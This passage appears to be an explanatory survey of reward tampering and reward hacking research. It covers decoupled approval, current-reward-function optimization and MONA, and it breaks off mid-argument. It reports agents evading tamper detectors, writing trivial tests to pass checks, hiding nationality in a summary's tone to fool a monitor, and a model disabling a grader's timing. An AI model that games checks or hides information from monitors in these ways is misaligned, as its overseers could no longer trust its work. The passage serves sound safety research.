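An agent that can disable the detector only has to go unnoticed until it does. After that, a longer run adds no risk and gives the agent more time to benefit. An agent can also limit its exposure by waiting. If it tampers only in the last 10 steps of a 500-step run, it still has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. The shop agent similarly deletes no reviews until November.

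Training can also teach an agent to avoid detection without disabling anything. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the reward, so the agent could change its reward by moving them. They trained a neural network to detect this tampering, penalized the agent based on the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability exceeded 50%.

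The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. After training against the detector, an agent still tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without triggering the detector. It had learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each one slightly. Testing a detector on existing forms of tampering can therefore greatly overestimate how often it will catch the forms that training will produce.

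### Asking about actions the agent didn't take

In the same paper, Uesato and colleagues propose a different solution, decoupled approval. At each step, the agent's policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. Training reinforces only the rated action, based on how useful the supervisor expects it to be in the long run.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to any rating recorded at that step. If training reinforces the action the agent carries out, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1. Suppose instead that training uses decoupled approval and the agent presses the button half the time. The button adds an average of 5 to the rating of either action, so working gets 6 and pressing gets 5. Training then favors work, even though the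 supervisor doesn't know that the button affects the ratings.

In general, let $k$ be the rated action, $\delta(s,k)$ its honest rating in state $s$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The term with $c$ disappears because $c$ is independent of $k$ and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor rates.

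This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. An example would be an agent persuading its supervisor that persuasion is a good idea. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating button presses. If the agent presses it half the time, pressing gets an average rating of 5 and working gets 1, so training favors the button. If the agent presses it less than 10% of the time, working still gets the higher rating. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that their method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough.

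The next table shows their results in the apple-collecting world.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level seen when the agent had nothing to gain from it. The remaining tampering presumably came from accidental collisions with the blocks. Most of the improvement came from replacing later rewards with approval, before any decoupling. In a Q-learning version of the experiment, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

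The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were probably better than a person's would be. A shop owner would have to judge in January whether actions would help the business by December, including some that the agent never carries out. Decoupled approval protects the owner's judgment from some kinds of influence, but it doesn't make the owner better at predicting.

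### Scoring the future by today's rule

A developer could also have the agent score predicted outcomes by the present reward rule, as some agents did in the grid world with rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and a current-RF agent maximizes the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

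$S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the reward rule at step $t$. Suppose the shop agent could persuade the owner to count only repeat customers' ratings, which tend to be higher. An ordinary agent would gain from the new rule, but a current-RF agent wouldn't, because it scores December's predicted results by January's rule.

In the grid world, one version of this agent protected its rule from correction. The other version collected diamonds as intended, and it plans as if the present rule will always guide its actions. Everitt and colleagues show that this second version has no incentive to influence the rule if two assumptions hold. The rule must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the score it gives a state of the world must not depend on what the rule will be in the future. The first assumption fails if people can see the rule, because the agent might then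 change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The method doesn't protect the information that the rule uses. If January's rule is the average rating in the database, deleting bad reviews raises the predicted score without changing the rule. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead, since an agent that deletes a complaint still believes that the customer was unhappy. But this requires a way to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and if the rule was wrong from the start, the agent will still pursue the wrong goal.

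Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a practical training method. When the agent gets an unexpected reward, the method predicts how the agent would behave with and without learning from that experience. It scores both predictions with the agent's current estimate of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In one task, a simulated robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding still near a hidden button. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to exploit such bonuses. Agents trained with the new method avoided them and did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

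The method needs some initial experience without hacking, so that the agent can learn what normal rewards look like. It also needs accurate estimates of the return. If these are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, accepting an experience can't reduce the agent's true performance by more than $2\epsilon$ compared with discarding it. But predictions can be corrupted too. In one grid world, putting on a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato plant. Opryshko and colleagues gave the method a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect. An agent that has to learn from its own observations might not have such a model.

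## Can training on shorter horizons remove the incentive?

Training on shorter horizons can remove the incentive for hacks that take several steps, if the evaluator scores each action without seeing what it leads to. It doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. The agent also loses good strategies whose value the evaluator can't recognize in advance, and researchers disagree about how much that would limit a capable agent.

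### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

Ordinary training reinforces the shop agent's January request for database access because of the reward that arrives in December. A developer could prevent this by crediting each action only for its immediate reward, but then training wouldn't reinforce finding a better supplier in January either. Farquhar and colleagues propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which an overseer estimates how useful each action will be later, and the agent receives that estimate immediately as part of its reward. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule.

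In state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode. MONA favors the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The sum over later rewards has disappeared.

Suppose finding a better supplier lowers the agent's reward by 1 in January and raises it by 5 by December. Getting database access doesn't change the reward at first, but raises it by 3 once the agent has deleted the bad reviews. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the supplier search with 4 and the request for access with 3. With MONA, an owner who expects the new supplier to earn 4 gives the search an approval of 4, which comes to 3 after the January loss. The same owner sees no use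 for the access and gives the request an approval of 0. Training still reinforces the search, even though the owner's forecast for the supplier was too low.

A developer can apply MONA by recording complete runs, cutting them into one-step episodes, adding the overseer's approval to each, and then using an ordinary training algorithm. The overseer gives this approval during training, so it can spend much longer on each judgment than would be practical while an agent is working for a customer.

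A model trained on short horizons can still perform well over longer ones. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the future reward the expert would collect after it. At every step, the agent picks the best action assuming the expert will take over afterward, and that action is at least as good as the one the expert would have chosen.

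However, this result is about measured reward. An overseer who correctly predicted a skilled cheater's measured reward, and used that prediction as the approval signal, would teach the agent to cheat, so the approval has to reflect what the overseer wants.

### Approval-directed agents and process supervision

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action their overseer would rate highest instead of the one expected to produce the best outcome. MONA turns a similar idea into a training objective.

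It also resembles process supervision, which Uesato and a different group of colleagues applied to mathematics problems in 2022 by rewarding individual steps of a solution. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argued more broadly for building AI systems out of steps that people can understand and supervise directly. They gave most of the credit for the ideas to Christiano and Uesato.

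Process supervision doesn't necessarily shorten the horizon, because training can still add up the scores for all the steps. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way learns to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final reward, which may make its hacks harder to detect. Developers therefore have to decide separately whether to supervise the process and how long the training horizon should be.

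| How the evaluator scores an action | Action gets credit for its own score only | Action also gets credit for later scores |
|---|---|---|
| By judging the action itself | MONA | Process supervision with ordinary reinforcement learning |
| By what happens afterward | Approval based on completed runs | Ordinary outcome-based training |

### Which incentives disappear

An agent has a control incentive over anything it could gain by influencing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent taking action $a_i$ has a control incentive over every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode, while a MONA agent has one only over the state its action immediately affects, the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$.

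The proof follows the arrows in a causal diagram. In ordinary training, there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

to every later reward $r_j$, where $s_i$ now stands for the state right after the action. MONA doesn't count later rewards when it scores $a_i$, so none of the later states lies on a path to anything that training is trying to increase.

The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. If the shop agent makes up a convincing reason for needing database access, the owner may approve the request, and training will reinforce the lie. But training gives it no reason to spend January befriending the owner to get easier approval in March.

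The theorem doesn't rule out longer hacks. The agent might get database access for a legitimate sales report and later notice that it can delete reviews. If the ratings count toward its reward in the same step, MONA would reinforce the deletion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete the first half of a hack by accident this way, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole plan.

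### Two experiments with language models

Farquhar and colleagues first compared ordinary training with MONA on the coding task where a model writes its own tests and the evaluator checks them for correctness but not for coverage. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training credited the tests for the program's later score as well as their own, while MONA credited them only for their own score.

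The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer. They trained it on 649 problems, set aside another 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method.

Ordinary training produced clear reward hacking after about 500 steps. Asked for a program to sort a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. That list is already in order, so the agent's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

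The ordinary agent earned more measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents tried writing overly easy tests during training, so a failure to discover the hack doesn't explain MONA's success.

In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Another model penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the applications so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, so the best average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

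The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the penalty. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the agent warned that the same figures left very little disposable income.

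Changing the nationalities on a whole set of applications sharply reduced the ordinary agent's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The change had little effect on the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4.

The ordinary agent's hack also developed during training. At first, an untrained copy of the model could make similar decisions from the summaries, because a negative summary makes most readers more likely to reject the loan. Later, the agent became better than the copy at decoding its own summaries. By then the hack was genuinely multi-step, with its two steps working together.

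A model can learn to hide information even when the monitor doesn't penalize it for stating that information openly. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty for suspicious text, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried doing so openly.

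This accident suggests that removing a monitor's penalty may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning visible. The reward for a correct decision was enough for the model to learn the encoding. MONA removes that incentive by not rewarding the summary for the decision.

A third language-model experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training did not settle on the hack, even though the long horizon made it profitable. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more highly in half of them. Ordinary training should have favored taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some used their opening bids as a code, but they eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues blame the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes.

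### Changing only the horizon

The camera grid world is the most direct test of whether a longer optimization horizon encourages tampering. Both language-model experiments had only two steps, so the horizon was either one step or the whole episode. In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one step to 50 while keeping the task and the evaluator the same.

On a 4-by-4 grid, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. It can push in both boxes only by blocking the camera. Suppose the intended route, which pushes in one box, takes 8 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20. The intended route earns $1-0.08=0.92$, and the blocking route earns $2-0.20=1.80$. Blocking the camera would stop being worthwhile only if it added at least 100 steps, but an episode lasts at most 50.

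To calculate the approval, the researchers worked out how an agent would behave if a second box subtracted 1 point instead of adding 1. They then scored each action by how well that well-behaved agent could do afterward. They added random errors of different sizes to these scores to imitate a less reliable overseer.

With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When approval was less accurate, the agent failed the task more often at short horizons and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors in the approval, it performed well without hacking at some intermediate horizons.

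The length of the hack also mattered. In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared, as the break-even argument would predict. But a developer usually won't know how long the shortest hack is, so they can't use this result to choose a safe horizon.

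These experiments used value iteration, an algorithm that calculates the best action in every state, so the results don't depend on whether an agent happens to discover the hack. They show that a longer horizon changes which behavior earns the most reward. Neural networks trained by trial and error gave similar results. A network that always blocked the camera stopped doing so when trained with MONA, after about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behavior from scratch.

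This is good evidence that horizon length can cause tampering, but the grid world is tiny and its designers built the hack into it. The result can't show how often long-horizon training would produce tampering in agents that write software or run shops.

### Why the overseer shouldn't wait for the result

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's forecasts by checking what happened next. For each summary, they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the reward for that decision as the approval.

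The hidden encoding returned because the trained agent still gained from influencing the frozen copy, even though it gained nothing from helping its future self. It learned to write negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, and these led the copy to reject the applicants without revealing why. Each summary received credit only for its own approval, as MONA requires, but that approval now depended on the outcome.

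Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to set approval, from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can mislead the overseer, and can learn only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can mislead the overseer about the action |
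| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a successful hack without revealing that it is one |
| Finishes the task personally and uses the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack by accident |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | The incentives are the same as in ordinary training |

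They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The third shows that better forecasts aren't always safer. Traders betting on the reward for a loan decision might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning how the agent had obtained the reward.

Hindsight feedback worked better for the shopping chatbot, which couldn't affect the simulated outcome. But the frozen loan officer read exactly what the agent had written.

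### When the overseer has to learn

The grid world's approval was calculated using perfect knowledge of the intended behavior. No such calculation exists for most real tasks, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing it with a learned overseer. The overseer's approval was the probability that an action would lead to the intended behavior minus the probability that it would lead to hacking, each estimated by a separate simple model.

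| | Ordinary training | MONA with ideal approval | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

In the best result from a learned overseer, shown in the last column, the agent avoided hacking but usually failed the task. An agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and push in two, so the absence of hacking doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

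The figures also don't show how much the learned overseer reduced performance. Heath took the first two columns from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, and those agents had trained about 650 times as long as the one with the learned overseer. Most of the new results also came from a single training run. More training might bring that agent close to 99.9%, or teach it to exploit mistakes in the learned overseer. Finding out would require training all three agents for the same length of time.

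### Good strategies that look bad

In a 2016 game of Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an expert overseer would have given it a low score.

Farquhar and colleagues would give up some unfamiliar good strategies to avoid unfamiliar bad ones once agents become much more capable than their overseers. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the measure of success is flawed, a strange plan that scores well may be an excellent strategy or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

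An agent trained with MONA can still surpass its overseer to some extent, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing it. A shop owner might never think of a particular supplier but would immediately recognize a good offer from one. The agent could also work faster and consider more options than any person.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the loss of capability could be much greater. His *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) examines an earlier description of the same basic idea, in which people occasionally check an agent's proposed action before it happens and train the agent only on that judgment. Byrnes agrees that this would stop training from gradually reinforcing unnoticed power-seeking, but doubts that such an agent could accomplish anything significant.

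Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out, and that the boss will then judge the email. This employee cares only about how the email looks, not whether it works. An ordinary employee who doesn't care about the company still expects to deal with the reply.

One problem is that an overseer may lack the context to judge a single action. Suppose an agent designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This could be the right question, but an overseer who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from many similar questions that would achieve nothing. To judge it, the overseer might have to repeat much of the agent's work.

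Information gathering is even harder for an overseer to judge. An agent might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules, but the overseer can't see whether it is unsure. Training would therefore favor purchases that look informative to the overseer, which may differ from those that would help the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues don't address Byrnes directly, but their paper suggests partial answers. The overseer can research each judgment thoroughly, and the agent can explain its reasons, although explaining them gives it more opportunity to mislead. Approval also doesn't have to be perfect. In the coding experiment, the overseer ignored how well the tests covered the problem, and the agent still learned to write good programs.

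That experiment doesn't answer the objection about context, because each task took only two steps and the overseer could understand it from a short description. Byrnes was also writing about a future AI that learns more like a human brain, and he cautions that the criticism may not apply to language models. A language model has already learned a lot about airplane design before reinforcement learning begins, so it may need less feedback from real results.

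Some of the overseer's mistakes would also be easy to correct. If an agent booking a restaurant clicks on the menu by mistake and the overseer approves, the overseer can see the wrong page at the next step and approve going back. The agent would waste a click but still book the table. But a mistake in an airplane design may not become visible until hundreds of steps later.

### How large should a step be?

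MONA can't prevent single-step hacks, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering a user.

How many steps a hack takes depends partly on how the developer divides the work into steps. o3 copied the grader's answer and disabled the grader's timing in one submission. If the developer treats the whole submission as a single step, MONA offers no protection beyond the overseer's ability to read the code. Splitting the work into smaller edits would let the overseer judge the change to the timing separately.

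Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. They admit that this may be a severe restriction for very capable agents. If one command can release a damaging program onto the internet, dividing the rest of the task into small steps doesn't help much.

Smaller steps also mean more judgments. If a developer trains on 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, ordinary outcome-based training needs 10,000 final scores, while scoring every step would take 10 million. The developer could have people judge a sample and train a model to judge the rest, but then the agent might learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

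Some work may not divide into steps that anyone can judge separately. A single price cut at the shop could be part of a good plan to attract regular customers or the start of a ruinous price war. To tell which, the overseer would need to know the rest of the plan. Letting the agent write out a whole plan for approval would help, but it would also make each step larger and harder to check.

Developers can compromise by giving each action credit for a limited number of later steps and using approval for everything beyond them. Unlike discounting, this cuts off more distant rewards completely. A longer horizon generally makes the agent more capable and allows longer hacks, but not always. In one small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the two-step agent takes a reward that leads to a large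 loss.

### Motives that training didn't reward

Removing an incentive from training doesn't ensure that a model has no long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite AI safety researcher Richard Ngo's argument that a model trained on short horizons may still learn to plan ahead by itself.

Byrnes explains how this could happen even if training works as intended. To predict what an overseer will approve, an agent needs to predict the future, because the overseer cares about the future. If the agent starts to want some of the outcomes it predicts, this will usually help it earn approval, so training would usually not remove the desire. The agent might act against the overseer's wishes only later, when it finds an opportunity that never came up in training. MONA reduces one cause of dangerous behavior, but developers would still need ways to find out what a model wants.

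MONA also wouldn't stop an outer loop from bringing back the long horizon, for example if a developer kept whichever shop agent had the highest ratings after a year.

### Use by developers

No developer appears to have reported using MONA to train a released model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists it as a possible remedy for deception by AI agents but doesn't describe any practical use. One common kind of chatbot training already resembles MONA, because it reinforces each reply based only on that reply's rating. Training an agent on the result of a whole run replaces that short horizon with a longer one.

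Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They would improve monitoring first, because they expect that developers can notice and fix most reward hacking before it causes a catastrophe. They make an exception for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to find them all.

That advice dates from 2025. In 2026, OpenAI discovered only after the attack on Hugging Face that training had rewarded one of its agents for breaking into a software library and copying the code. With MONA, the break-in would have earned credit only if the overseer had approved of it. But once the agent had access, copying the code could still have earned a high reward in a single step.
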